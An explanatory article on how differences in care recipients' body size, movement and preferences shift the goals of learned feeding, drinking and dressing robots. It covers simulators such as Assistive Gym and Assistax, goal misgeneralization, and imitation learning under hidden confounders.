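# How care recipients' size, movement and preferences shift the goals of learned feeding, drinking and dressing robots

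## What is a learned care robot trained to do?

Physically assistive robots help people with everyday acts that involve contact with the body, such as eating, drinking, dressing and washing. Most are arms with a tool at the end (a spoon, a cup, a gripper that holds a garment), mounted on a wheelchair, a table or a mobile base. A learned care robot moves according to a policy, a rule that a computer has fitted to experience or to examples. The policy computes the next movement from what the robot senses at one instant, such as its joint angles, the force at the tool and the position of the person's head.

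The policy has to achieve a goal that depends on the care recipient's body. In feeding, for example, the spoon must reach the person's mouth at a speed and pressure that person can tolerate. But a policy learns from one group of people, real or simulated, and then serves another. If the two groups differ in size, movement or preferences, the distribution of goals in use differs from the distribution in training. This mismatch is called goal distribution shift. Much of the direct evidence about it comes from simulators, especially *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019), which was released for research on care robots.

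The same researchers cite United States census figures showing that 85 million people, 27.2 percent of the population, had a disability in 2014, and about 55 million had a severe one. Those figures cover every kind of disability, so they give only an upper limit on the number of people who need someone to feed them. Those who do mainly have impaired arms and upper bodies.

### One attempt at each task

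In Assistive Gym, a simulated feeding attempt begins with the food already on the spoon, which leaves out the hard problem of picking it up. The simulated person sits in a wheelchair with their head turned at a random angle. Ten times a second, the policy receives the state of the arm and the position and orientation of the head, then moves each of the arm's seven joints slightly. The robot has to carry the food to the mouth without spilling it and put it inside. The attempt ends after 20 seconds.

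Some commercial feeding devices stop at a preset point in front of the face, and users have to move their heads the rest of the way to reach the food. *Active robot-assisted feeding with a general-purpose mobile manipulator* describes a PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms, that carried food all the way to the mouths of people with motor impairments, so they had to move their heads less. The closer a robot brings food to the mouth, the more precisely it has to locate the mouth.

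In drinking tasks, the robot starts out holding a cup. It brings the rim to the person's lips and tilts the cup to pour. Tilting too early spills water on the person's chest, and tilting too steeply pours it into the mouth too fast.

In the dressing task, the robot starts with a hospital gown in its gripper. It moves the sleeve opening to the person's left hand, pulls it over the fist, and then pulls the sleeve along the forearm and upper arm towards the shoulder. The sleeve's next target keeps moving up the arm, and the fabric can catch on the way. Researchers also disagree on what counts as success. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021), which used the same simulator, described the dressing goal as getting the sleeve to the hand, which would leave the arm undressed.

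### Two ways to learn

In reinforcement learning, the policy improves by trial and error. After each movement the learning system receives a number, the reward, and adjusts the policy to increase the total over an attempt. Nobody shows the robot how to move, so the designer can guide it only through the reward, which must be chosen carefully. A sparse reward is given only on success, for instance when food enters the mouth, and a policy that begins with near-random movements may rarely receive it. A dense reward is also given for progress along the way. In *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models*, Turcato, Iovino and colleagues (2025) judged sparse rewards insufficient for real-world tasks and still counted reward design among the field's open difficulties.

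Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert's movements from recordings, called demonstrations, instead of using a reward. The expert can be a human caregiver or, in simulation, another policy that already performs the task well. The recordings often omit the reasons for the movements. For example, if a caregiver slows down because the person dislikes speed, the recording contains only the slow movement.

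### Why training starts in simulation

Erickson and colleagues trained each policy on 50,000 simulated attempts of 20 seconds each. On a real person, that would take more than eleven days without a pause, and in the early attempts the arm would move more or less at random near the person's face. No frail person should have to go through that, so the arm makes its mistakes on a computer model in a simulator, which can also run many copies of the model at once.

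Learning from demonstrations would take fewer attempts, but someone has to collect the demonstrations. Wu, Tong and colleagues point out in *Embodiment Meets Environment* that existing datasets least represent the people who most need robotic help. For comparison, they cite RT-1, a general-purpose robot model trained on about 130,000 demonstrations that took 17 months to gather, without the risk of putting a spoon into someone's mouth. A few datasets record human caregivers at work, but in their assessment none captures the full complexity of physical contact between a robot and a person. Researchers therefore use simulated people, and whoever writes the simulator decides what those people are like.

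The drawback of training in simulation is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between simulated and real physics, sensing and people. In Assistive Gym, water and food are both small spheres, which behave differently from real yoghurt. A real person who coughs also behaves differently from the simulated person. Designers usually address the gap with domain randomization, which means varying the simulator's settings during training so that the policy learns to handle a range of conditions, ideally including the real ones. However, this doesn't directly prepare the policy for variation that the designer didn't think to include.

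### Assistive Gym

The simulator offers six tasks: feeding, drinking, dressing, bed bathing, scratching an itch, and lifting a person's arm back onto the bed. Four commercial robots can attempt them. The PR2 and Baxter have two arms, Sawyer has one, and the Jaco is a lighter arm that mounts on a wheelchair. Before each attempt, the software tries 100 positions for the robot's base, except for the Jaco's, which is fixed. It picks the position from which the arm can reach the most target poses without a collision. A crowded bedroom would allow less choice. The software then moves the tool by up to 5 cm in each direction so that the policy can't learn just one path.

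The simulated person has 40 movable joints and has male and female versions, both with 50th-percentile size, weight and joint limits. At every step, a neural network that other researchers had trained on motion-capture data checks whether each arm is in a position a human arm could reach. If one isn't, the simulator returns it to its position in the previous step.

For each new simulated person the software also draws one of three impairments at random:

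- Tremor adds an offset to the intended angle of the head or arm joints. The offset changes sign at every time step, $q_t = \bar q + \epsilon(-1)^{t \bmod 2}$, where $\bar q$ is the intended angle and $\epsilon$ lies anywhere between 0 and 20 degrees.
- Weakness multiplies the greatest torque that each joint can produce by a factor between 0.25 and 1.
- Limited range of motion multiplies the limits of each joint by a factor between 0.5 and 1.

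These models are crude. They simulate a tremor that swings by the same angle at a fixed rhythm, which is easier to anticipate than one that comes and goes. Many care recipients also have both weakness and stiffness, but the standard draw never produces the two together.

The simulator represents care recipients' preferences as seven penalties. At each step, it computes all seven, multiplies those relevant to the task by their weights and subtracts the sum from the reward.

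| What the penalty covers | Weight |
|---|---|
| High speed of the robot's tool | 0.25 |
| Force on the body away from the target | 0.01 |
| Force above 10 newtons near the target | 0.05 |
| Food or water spilled on the person | 1.0 |
| Food or water entering the mouth at high speed | 1.0 |
| Force of the garment on the body | 0.01 |
| High pressure from large tools | 0.01 |

The penalties have different units, so a weight of 1.0 for spilling doesn't make a spill a hundred times worse than a push. Erickson and colleagues used this one set of baseline weights throughout. Their simulated people differed in impairment and posture, but they all had the same preferences and hardly differed in size, since there were only two bodies. Tennenholtz and colleagues later varied mass, height and the preference weights as well.

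Tennenholtz and colleagues also wrote out the simulator's default reward as a weighted sum of four parts:

$$r = w_1 \cdot \text{distance to goal} + w_2 \cdot \text{action} + w_3 \cdot \text{task reward} + w_4 \cdot \text{preference score}$$

The distance term makes the reward dense because the penalty shrinks as the spoon gets closer to the mouth. The action term penalizes large movements, which discourages jerking. Both terms are common well beyond care robots. For example, the Farama Foundation's documentation for a simple two-jointed reaching arm defines one penalty proportional to the distance between fingertip and target and another equal to the square of the action's size. The third term rewards the task itself: getting food into the mouth for feeding, tilting the cup and getting the spheres swallowed for drinking, and getting the sleeve onto the arm for dressing. The preference score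 is the weighted sum of the penalties in the table.

Setting $w_1$ to zero gives the sparse reward that Tennenholtz and colleagues used for part of their work. This reward no longer guides the robot towards the mouth but still penalises movement, so a policy that hasn't yet succeeded by chance could score quite well by keeping still.

All four parts add up to one number, so a policy can trade comfort for success, or success for comfort, at a rate set by the weights. A care recipient would probably not describe a meal as a trade-off between the two.

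Erickson and colleagues trained their policies with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning method that changes the policy in small, bounded steps. Training took 2 hours for scratching, 19 hours for drinking and about six days for dressing, which took longest because simulating cloth requires a lot of computation. At first, the simulated person tried to hold still. In a second set-up, the simulated person also had a policy, trained alongside the robot's and on the same reward, and this raised the success rate of the best robot by 30.4 percentage points on average. This simulated person was about as cooperative as a partner can be, unlike anyone in a care home, because it was trained on exactly the robot's reward and had practised with that robot for thousands of attempts. The researchers noted that earlier dressing systems had transferred skills from simulation to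 real robots, and that controllers from Assistive Gym would need further work before they could do the same.

### What Assistax changed

Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025), in *Assistax*, rebuilt the idea for graphics processors, which can run a thousand or more simulated attempts at once. They report simulation up to 412 times faster than in Assistive Gym, and 228 times faster for feeding. Those ratios compare 1,024 parallel copies on a graphics processor with a single copy on an ordinary one, so training time is a fairer guide. A run that takes about 8.3 hours in the older simulator takes roughly 20 minutes in Assistax. They caution that even this comparison is only indicative, because the two set-ups differ in more than simulation speed.

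Assistax gives up some realism for speed. It simulates only rigid bodies with simple shapes, so it has no cloth for a dressing task. Its five tasks are feeding, tooth brushing, scratching, bed bathing and arm lifting, so it cannot replace Assistive Gym for drinking or dressing. It also gives the policy some information that a real robot would have to estimate, such as the exact distance from spoon to mouth.

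However, Assistax models people in more detail than Assistive Gym, which penalises speed and force in the same way for everyone. Each simulated person in Assistax can have a preferred range for both, by default 0.06 to 0.14 metres per second and 1.5 to 3.5 newtons. The preference reward is full inside the range, drops to about 61 percent just outside it, and then decreases along a bell curve. A further penalty discourages repeated poking. Together, the preferences make up 40 to 50 percent of the reward that a policy could collect at each step.

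Hinckeldey and colleagues trained 630 simulated people with different preferences and impairments for each task. They published them so that others can test a robot's policy on simulated people it was not trained with. In the feeding task, the simulated people can turn and nod their heads towards or away from the spoon. The developers acknowledge that the simulated people do not capture the full complexity of human behaviour.

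### A new person in every episode

Both simulators fit a mathematical form that Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor introduced in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2015) for websites whose visitors vary in age, gender and location. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and a reward. Hallak and colleagues added a context, a hidden parameter that stays fixed while the process runs and affects both the rule and the reward. *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (2017) equivalently describes a family of ordinary decision processes, one for each context, that share their states and actions.

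For a care robot the context $x$ is whatever stays the same about the person during one attempt, or episode, such as height, tremor or preferred speed. In the notation of Tennenholtz and colleagues an episode runs like this:

1. The environment draws a context $x$ from a distribution $\rho_o$, and then a starting state $s_0$ that may depend on $x$.
2. At each step $t$ the policy picks an action $a_t$.
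3. The robot receives the reward $r(s_t, a_t, x)$.
4. The next state comes from the transition probabilities $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, x)$, and the cycle repeats from step 2 with the same $x$.

The context can change the reward for a movement or the movement's physical effect. For example, a preferred speed changes the reward, while a weak shoulder changes what happens to the arm when the sleeve pulls on it.

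Some set-ups give the policy access to the context $x$ and others do not. Hallak and colleagues assumed that the policy has no access to it. Tennenholtz and colleagues let the robot observe the context while it works but left the context out of the demonstrations. Assistax passes the preferences to the robot as seven extra numbers, as if the care recipient had filled in an accurate questionnaire beforehand. Erickson and colleagues list the positions of the body among the inputs for Assistive Gym, but not impairment or preference, so a policy there can detect a tremor only through its effects.

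The shorter name "contextual decision process" has two meanings. In *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016), the context is the observation at each step, so it changes from step to step. The meaning used by Hallak and colleagues, in which the context stays the same from the first movement to the last, suits a care robot.

Training looks for the policy with the highest value, which Tennenholtz and colleagues define as

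$$v(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, x)\right]$$

$\pi$ is the policy, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over everything random, including which person is drawn. Suppose nine in ten simulated people have a steady head and one in ten has a tremor, and a policy earns 0.95 with the first group and 0.20 with the second. Its value is 0.875. Training would select this policy over one that earns 0.87 with everybody, even though it does much worse for people with tremor.

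## How do a person's size, movement and preferences change the goal?

An unusual height or an unusual wish can defeat a policy just as a tremor can. To compare these causes, write the goal as a function $g(x,t)$, where $x$ is the person's context and $t$ is the time since the attempt began. For feeding, the function has five parts:

$$g(x,t) = \big(p(x,t),\; d(x,t),\; V(x),\; F(x),\; \tau(x)\big)$$

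The point $p$ is where the food has to arrive, and $d$ is the direction from which the spoon may approach. $V$ and $F$ are the ranges of speed and force that the person accepts, and $\tau$ is the moment when they are ready for the bite. A spoon that reaches the mouth at time $T$ meets the goal only if it is close enough to $p(x,T)$ and satisfies the conditions on direction, speed, force and timing.

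In drinking, $p$ is a point on the lips, and the goal also includes a tilt that gets steeper as the cup empties. In dressing, $p$ moves up the arm ahead of the sleeve, so the goal is a path.

In these terms, goal distribution shift means that the same function $g$ produces a different distribution of goals in use than in training because the contexts differ.

### Size

Body size is only part of what sets the height of a seated person's mouth. The height above the floor is a sum,

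$$h(x,t) = c(x) + b(x) + m(x,t),$$

where $c$ is the height of the seat, $b$ the distance from the seat to the mouth, and $m$ the movement during the attempt.

Steinfeld, Paquet and colleagues (2010), in *Anthropometry of Wheeled Mobility Project*, measured 495 wheelchair and scooter users in three cities in the north-eastern United States. They used a jointed probe to record the three-dimensional positions of points on the body and the chair. Eye height averaged 115.2 cm, with a standard deviation of 7.7 cm, and ranged from 89.8 to 138.7 cm, a difference of almost half a metre. The body points included the outer corner of the eye but none on the mouth, so mouth height has to be estimated from eye height, which works only while the head is upright.

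The chair seems to account for much of that spread. In the same survey, scooter users sat 7.2 cm taller on average than manual wheelchair users, measured from the floor, although the survey included only 30 scooter users. *A Method for Custom-Contoured Cushion Fabrication Based on Pressure Mapping* reports that the seat heights of ten wheelchair users had a standard deviation of 7 cm and did not correlate with leg length, although ten people are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

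*Study of Anthropometry, Range of Motion, and Muscle Strength* gives the sitting heights of men with spinal cord injuries as 83.3 cm at the 5th percentile and 95.6 cm at the 95th. If those heights follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation for the body alone is about 3.7 cm. Combining that with 7 cm for the seat, assuming the two are independent, gives 7.9 cm, close to what Steinfeld and colleagues measured for the eyes. The three samples are unrelated, so the match may be luck. Still, a simulator that varies the body but not the chair probably leaves out a large part of the variation. Assistive Gym leaves out nearly all of it because it uses two average bodies.

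A person's size affects where the lips are in drinking, just as it affects where the mouth is in feeding. A low mouth also leaves the robot less room above the tray or armrest to tilt the cup. In dressing, size changes how far the robot must pull the sleeve. Among the men with spinal cord injuries, forward reach (a rough stand-in for arm length) ranged from 65.3 cm at the 5th percentile to 77.3 cm at the 95th. A policy that pulls the sleeve a fixed distance would leave the garment short of the shoulder on a long arm and drag it against the shoulder on a short one.

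Data on body size are scarcest for the people most likely to need feeding. Steinfeld and colleagues recruited some participants from assisted living facilities and day programmes for frail older adults, but accepted only people who could propel a chair independently. Bragança, Costa and colleagues reviewed 41 articles on the body dimensions of wheelchair users and found limited information, with measurements, samples and methods that differed too much for good comparisons. Samples can also be small. The U.S. Access Board summarises a 1989 study of spinal cord injury, meant for device designers, that measured about 32 people.

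### Movement

Tremor makes $m(x,t)$ swing back and forth. If the mouth is 15 cm from the joint that nods the head, Assistive Gym's strongest tremor (20 degrees) moves it about 5 cm above and then 5 cm below its intended position. A spoon might still enter the mouth between swings. Drinking from a cup is harder because the rim has to stay on the lip while the water flows. In dressing, the fingers of a trembling hand can catch the edge of the sleeve opening as it approaches.

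When a person turns their head, both the position of the mouth and the direction it faces change. A robot that corrects only for position would bring the spoon to the corner of the mouth. A cup also has to turn with the face, or the drink will pour down the person's cheek.

Spasms are harder to anticipate. *SPARCS* (Madan, Jenamani and colleagues, 2022) documents the care of six people with disabilities, using invented names. A stroke left one of them, Morgan, quadriplegic and mute. His occasional spasms can throw his limbs against the walls of a small bathroom, so his caregivers watch for them constantly while they bathe him. If he had a spasm while a robot was dressing him, his arm could move suddenly inside the garment.

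Weakness changes the goal by taking away the person's help. If a feeding robot relies on the person to lean in, its goal is the region of positions from which that person can take the food, and a weak or stiff neck shrinks this region. *Simulating Safe Bite Transfer in Robot-Assisted Feeding with a Soft Head* (2025) points out that leaning forward can be tiring or impossible for people with severe limits in the neck and upper body, which has led researchers to study delivery inside the mouth. For these people the goal moves a few centimetres further in, and the task changes because it now involves contact with the lips, teeth and tongue. Someone who can't tip their head back needs the cup tilted more steeply, and a robot dressing someone with a weak arm has to guide the sleeve along the arm wherever it rests.

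These sources contain fewer measurements of movement than of size. Steinfeld and colleagues recorded body dimensions at rest and tested reaching, gripping and steering. Madan and colleagues measured muscle strength and how far each joint could move, both when the person moved it and when someone else did. Those ranges show which poses a head can reach, but not how often or how fast it moves between them. For involuntary movement, Madan and colleagues pointed to the offset formula from Assistive Gym. A designer would want recordings of the mouth's position over the few seconds of a real bite, for people with particular conditions, but neither group provides them.

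### Preferences

A person's size and movement mostly change $p$ and $d$. Preferences also change the other terms, and two people whose mouths are in the same place can have different preferences.

Three of the six people whom Madan and colleagues documented need help with eating. Natalia, who has some neck movement, opens her mouth when she wants a bite and then leans forward to take the food off the fork. Jose, whose neck movement is much more limited, turns towards the helper to ask for a bite and opens their mouth to consent to it. They want the food placed a third of the way inside. Morgan also turns to his caregiver to ask, but his tongue moves so little that he can chew solid food only if it is placed near his lower left molar. A robot that learned from Natalia to wait for an open mouth before offering a bite would keep Jose waiting, because Jose opens their mouth only once the food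 is in front of it.

Placing food at Morgan's molar is more a need than a preference, and a policy may be unable to distinguish the two. The distinction matters for force, too. Morgan's caregiver presses down on his tongue while feeding him to avoid triggering his gag reflex, and a reward that penalizes every contact would train a robot not to do this.

Natalia's goal also depends on the occasion. When she watches television, she wants the fork to come to wherever her head is, so she barely has to move. When she eats with friends, she wants it at a fixed spot on her right, where the robot's arm doesn't distract anyone. Her body is the same at both meals, so the context $x$ has to describe the occasion as well as the person.

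People can also differ in how they want help with drinking and dressing. One person may want a slow trickle, and another a quick mouthful followed by a pause. Someone with a painful shoulder may want that arm put in the sleeve first and accept only a gentle pull.

### Changes between people, within an attempt and over months

Differences between people appear in $x$. A robot can encounter these differences on its first day, so better measurements at installation or training on a wider range of simulated people can help. Changes within an attempt appear in $t$, and the robot has to respond to them within a fraction of a second.

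$x$ itself changes over months. Someone with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively weakens the muscles, may lean forward for the spoon in spring but need food placed inside the mouth by winter. A profile that a therapist entered at installation would then be out of date. Steinfeld and colleagues called for a study that follows people over time because they lacked information on how ALS, multiple sclerosis, Parkinson's disease and post-polio syndrome change what people need from their equipment.

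Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, count movement as a distributional shift only if the rule governing it changes. Obstacles that always move one cell per step are not a shift, but a change to two cells per step is. By the same reasoning, a steady tremor like those in training is an ordinary part of the task, but a tremor that has grown stronger since training is a shift. Wibowo and colleagues also distinguish differences between training and deployment, which they call out-of-distribution, from changes during ongoing interaction, which they call non-stationarity. A care robot can face both if its first user differs from everyone in training and then gets weaker.

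### A policy that aims at the average mouth

Some invented numbers show how much a shift can cost. Suppose a feeding policy has no camera. It has learned to bring the spoon to the average mouth height in training, and a bite succeeds if the spoon arrives within 5 cm of the person's mouth. Mouth heights follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and their average in use differs from the average in training by $\delta$. The success rate is

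$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{5-\delta}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{-5-\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

| Mouth heights in use | $\delta$ (cm) | $\sigma$ (cm) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0 | 3 | 90% |
| Average 6 cm higher | 6 | 3 | 37% |
| Same average, twice the spread | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| Same average, spread as measured for eye heights | 0 | 7.7 | 48% |

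Both changes are plausible. A 6 cm move is less than the measured difference between manual wheelchairs and scooters, and the 3 cm spread in the first row is less than half the spread Steinfeld and colleagues found.

When the average moves, almost every miss is too low, so a technician can restore the original 90 percent by raising the target 6 cm. No single correction helps when the spread doubles, because the spoon is then too high for some people and too low for others.

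If heads stay still, the robot fails with the same people at every meal. It always feeds someone of average height but never someone whose mouth is 8 cm above the target. A 60 percent success rate across the population therefore means that four people in ten can't use the robot at all.

### When the robot sees the mouth

With a camera, the policy aims at the measured position of the mouth, so the error that matters is the measurement error plus any movement of the mouth after the last measurement. If the head is still and the measurement has a standard deviation of 1.5 cm, the robot succeeds more than 99 percent of the time. Shifting the average mouth height by 6 cm makes no difference, provided that the arm can reach the new height and the policy has learned to use it.

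*Demonstration-Based Robotic Feeding Using Dynamic Movement Primitives* (2026) describes a system of this kind. A dynamic movement primitive combines a spring-like pull towards an end point with a learned term that shapes the path, so a robot can keep the shape of a demonstrated movement but change where it ends. The system uses the detected mouth position as the end point. It does not track the mouth continuously, so the robot in effect aims at $p(x,0)$, the mouth's position at the start, and arrives at time $T$. If the head drifts at 5 cm per second during a two-second movement, the spoon misses by 10 cm.

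The camera's estimates can also be wrong in ways that depend on the person. *WheelPose* (2024) reports that existing software for estimating body pose does poorly on wheelchair users because the images it learned from include too few of them. Further training on artificial images of moving wheelchair users, generated in a game engine, improved the estimates. The problem remained in 2026, when *SAFER-Activities* found that every model it tested on a set of wheelchair images was least accurate at locating knees, ankles and heads, probably because part of the body is hidden when a person doesn't face the camera. These are whole-body views, and a camera on a feeding arm looks at the face from close up, so its errors may be smaller. But people do turn away between bites. If the software places the mouth 4 cm too low for everyone who leans on a side headrest, the formula gives 75 percent for that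 group, with $\delta = 4$ and $\sigma = 1.5$.

An accurate measurement doesn't guarantee the right movement either. A network trained only with mouths between 105 and 125 cm above the floor will still produce joint movements for a mouth at 138 cm, but training has never tested them. A conventional path planner avoids this by calculating the path from the arm's geometry, but it is still limited by the arm's length and the flexibility of the person's neck.

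Madan and colleagues examined that limit in a computer experiment with Natalia's neck measurements. They compared three ways to choose where the fork should meet her mouth:

- a single fixed head pose within her range;
- her current pose, with alternatives from the range of someone with full neck mobility;
- her current pose, with alternatives from her own measured range.

Planning with her own range of motion always found a workable path and required the least neck movement. The fixed pose also had a high success rate but would make her turn further. Planning as if she had full mobility did worse, presumably because it produced poses she can't take up. She would turn slightly less with a seven-joint arm (about 20 degrees on average) than with a six-joint arm (about 23). These results are for planned paths. When the researchers demonstrated the robot, people imitating the care recipients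 took the bites.

Cameras cannot detect every part of the goal, so the robot has to ask about some preferences or learn them from experience. For example, a policy that approaches at 0.10 metres per second would suit a simulated person with Assistax's default preferences, but another person might want half that speed, and the position of their mouth would not show it. In a separate study with 14 participants, Madan and colleagues tried to predict the order in which people eat the foods on a plate. They built a model from each person's stated tastes and updated it with six recorded meals. At the seventh meal, it predicted the choices significantly better than the same model without the updates, and better than random guessing. Six meals may be a reasonable time for learning the order in which someone likes to eat, but it is a long time for learning that the spoon approaches too fast.

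### Shifts that look alike

A robot that misses the mouth may be facing a different goal, different physics or different sensor readings, and the spill looks the same in each case. Wibowo and colleagues sort shifts by the part of the interaction that changed: the starting state, the sensing, the execution of the policy (for example on a less precise chip), the physical dynamics or the reward. Goal distribution shift can fall into several of these categories. A taller person changes the starting state, a new preferred speed changes the reward, and a stronger tremor changes the dynamics by altering how the mouth moves from one moment to the next.

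Goal shift is distinct from changed dynamics, which here means that the goal stays where it was but the same robot movement has a different physical effect. For example, thicker yoghurt sticks to the spoon, or a stiffer fabric drags. A weak arm that sags when the sleeve pulls on it is a borderline case, because the target moves but the robot caused the movement. If the arm would have stayed put had the robot kept still, the policy did not correctly account for the effect of its own pull, and more accurate arm tracking would only detect the sag after it happened.

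Sensing has changed when the mouth is where it would have been in training but the reading is different, for instance because of a new camera or a low sun. A person who slumps sideways is a borderline case, because their mouth has moved and the headrest now hides half of it. In a simulator, researchers can test what caused a failure by giving the policy the mouth's true position. If the policy then succeeds, sensing caused the failure, but if it still fails, it can't reach the new position or hasn't learned it.

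These distinctions affect how widely a test result generalizes. Wibowo and colleagues compared published benchmarks and ran three standard learning methods in small grid worlds. No method performed best under every kind of change, so success with one kind is weak evidence of success with another. For example, a dressing policy tested successfully on arms of many lengths may still fail with a heavier gown.

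### Goal misgeneralization

A policy can also remain skilful in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal, one that matched the right goal in training. This is called goal misgeneralization. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses a well-known example from the video game CoinRun, in which an agent must reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent ran and jumped as capably as before, but went past the coin to the right-hand wall.

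The equivalent in feeding would be a policy trained on people who nearly always face forward with their heads against the headrest. Moving to the mouth and moving to a point in front of the headrest then require the same movements. If a person leaned to one side, the policy would still move smoothly to the point in front of the headrest and miss the mouth.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved that ordinary training can permit this when the cases that would reveal it are rare. Suppose the total reward for an attempt ranges from 0 to 1, 2 percent of training attempts involve a head so far to the side that the headrest goal fails, and training stops once a policy is within 0.03 of the best possible average. A headrest-seeking policy passes because it can lose at most 0.02 on average, even if it scores nothing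 in those attempts. But if half of the attempts in use are of this kind and the policy loses more than 0.8 in each, its average falls short of the best policy's by more than $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. The theorem shows that such a policy can count as nearly optimal in training, but not that training will find it.

Domain randomization doesn't remove the problem by itself, because the cases that would expose a wrong goal can still be rare among random draws. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that it led to goal misgeneralization in grid worlds. Methods that repeatedly select the situations where the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable result worked better, though they sometimes failed too. The theoretical guarantee for these methods covers only situations that the training environment can generate, and it assumes that the reward is correct in the rare cases. For example, the methods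 can't select a pose with the head tilted onto a side support if the simulator can't produce it.

The policy that aims at the average mouth is a borderline case of goal misgeneralization. Without a camera, it misses because it has no information about the individual. If it receives an accurate mouth position but trains mostly on people of similar height, it may learn to ignore that input because aiming at the average works well enough. Its behavior looks the same, but this is now goal misgeneralization. A tester can check whether the policy uses the mouth position by moving only the simulated mouth and watching whether the spoon follows.

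A policy of this kind may also give no warning. Trinh and colleagues let the CoinRun agent request help from an expert whenever it was uncertain about its next action. This improved the results, but requesting help at random moments worked better. Most of the agent's requests came at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. Its internal state did not seem to represent the coin at all, so a coin in an unusual place did not make it less certain.

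## What goes wrong when demonstrations come from a different mix of people?

Demonstrations can mislead a robot even if it locates every mouth perfectly. A caregiver usually knows the person they are feeding, and may know that he chokes on large mouthfuls or that she hates being rushed. The caregiver acts on this knowledge, but the recordings don't include it. If the recorded people also differ from the people the robot will help, the robot can learn to do the wrong thing for everyone.

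Tennenholtz and colleagues worked this out mathematically and then tested it on simulated care tasks. They assume an expert whose policy $\pi^*$ is the best possible and depends on each person's context $x$. Each recording lists the states and actions of one attempt, $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$, and leaves out $x$. Two distributions of contexts matter:

- $\rho_e$ is the mix of people in the recordings, which the robot's designers don't know.
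- $\rho_o$ is the mix of people the robot serves. The robot can practise with them and observes each person's context.

A hospital could easily record its caregivers with stroke patients and delete the medical details for privacy. A robot trained on those recordings might then go to a home where most residents have ALS and a therapist types in each resident's details. Recordings may also lack a detail because nobody thought to collect it.

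Statisticians call $x$ a hidden confounder because it influences both the expert's actions and how well those actions turn out. They call the difference between $\rho_e$ and $\rho_o$ a covariate shift.

The kind of imitation learning that Tennenholtz and colleagues studied works by matching frequencies. Let $p_t$ be the probability that, with person $x$, a policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$. These probabilities combine into one frequency:

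$$d^{\pi}(s,a \mid x) = (1-\gamma)\big(p_0 + \gamma\, p_1 + \gamma^2 p_2 + \cdots\big)$$

This is the share of its time that the policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. The robot's frequencies, $d^{\pi}_{\rho_o}$, are averaged over the people it serves, while the expert's, $d^{\pi^*}_{\rho_e}$, are averaged over the people in the recordings. The learner adjusts $\pi$ until the two sets of frequencies match. It receives no reward, so this match is its only measure of success.

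### Delivering a cup

The paper's smallest example has three states and two actions, and it can be restated as a care task. A robot puts a cup on the left or right side of a tray. Type 1 people can use only their left hand, and type 2 people only their right. The robot earns a reward of 1 for putting the cup beside the usable hand and 0 otherwise. It observes each person's type when it serves them, but the recordings don't include the type.

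In 70 percent of the recordings, the cup goes left. Two rules fit:

- "Left for type 1, right for type 2" fits if 70 percent of the recorded people were type 1.
- "Right for type 1, left for type 2" fits if 30 percent of them were type 1.

If the expert followed the rule "left for type 1", the reverse rule would put every cup out of reach. More recordings wouldn't help, because both rules predict the same 70 percent, and even ten thousand deliveries would only estimate that figure more precisely.

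Matching the recordings can even favour the reverse of the expert's rule. Suppose 70 percent of the recorded people were type 1, so the expert sent 70 percent of the cups left, but the robot serves a home where only 30 percent are type 1. There, the robot would send 30 percent of the cups left if it followed the expert's rule, but 70 percent if it followed the reverse rule, exactly matching the recordings.

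A policy can also act partly at random, for instance by sending the cup to the left for 40 percent of type 2 people. The table gives the range of success among all policies that send exactly 70 percent of cups to the left.

| Type 1 people among those served | Worst success | Best success |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 100% |
| 50% | 20% | 80% |
| 30% | 0% | 60% |

In the middle row, a policy that always goes left for type 1 and goes left 40 percent of the time for type 2 sends 70 percent of the cups left and succeeds with 80 percent of people. If it swaps the two types, it still sends 70 percent left but succeeds with only 20 percent of people.

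When Tennenholtz and colleagues define the set of policies that fit the recordings, they consider only deterministic ones, so only the expert's rule remains in the first row. However, more than one rule can remain even without a shift. If half of each group is type 1, the reverse rule also fits. For ties like this, they suggest picking one of the fitting rules at random at the start of each attempt. The robot would then put half the cups out of reach, which is better than all of them but still unacceptable in a care home.

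A little extra information would settle the cup example. If the hospital could label one recording with the person's type, or just confirm that most of the recorded people were type 1, that would rule out the reverse rule.

### When people want different things

Theorem 2 in the paper generalises the cup example. It assumes that there are at least as many contexts as actions and that an action has the same physical effect whoever the person is. Under these conditions, there are always two expert policies with the following properties:

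- For some pair of mixes of people, the two policies produce identical recordings.
- Each policy is the best possible under one reward and the worst possible under the other.

A learner that knows neither the reward nor $\rho_e$ therefore cannot tell which of the two to copy. In the paper, the "catastrophic" policy is the one with the lowest average reward, and the term does not imply that anyone is injured.

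The theorem proves that such pairs exist. It doesn't prove that every set of recordings is useless, and it allows the recorded mix to be anything at all. A designer often knows more than that. In an appendix, Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore limit how far the odds of each context can differ between the two groups. If $O_o(x)$ stands for the odds of context $x$ among the people served and $O_e(x)$ for its odds among the recorded people, the limit is

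$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{O_o(x)}{O_e(x)} \le \Gamma.$$

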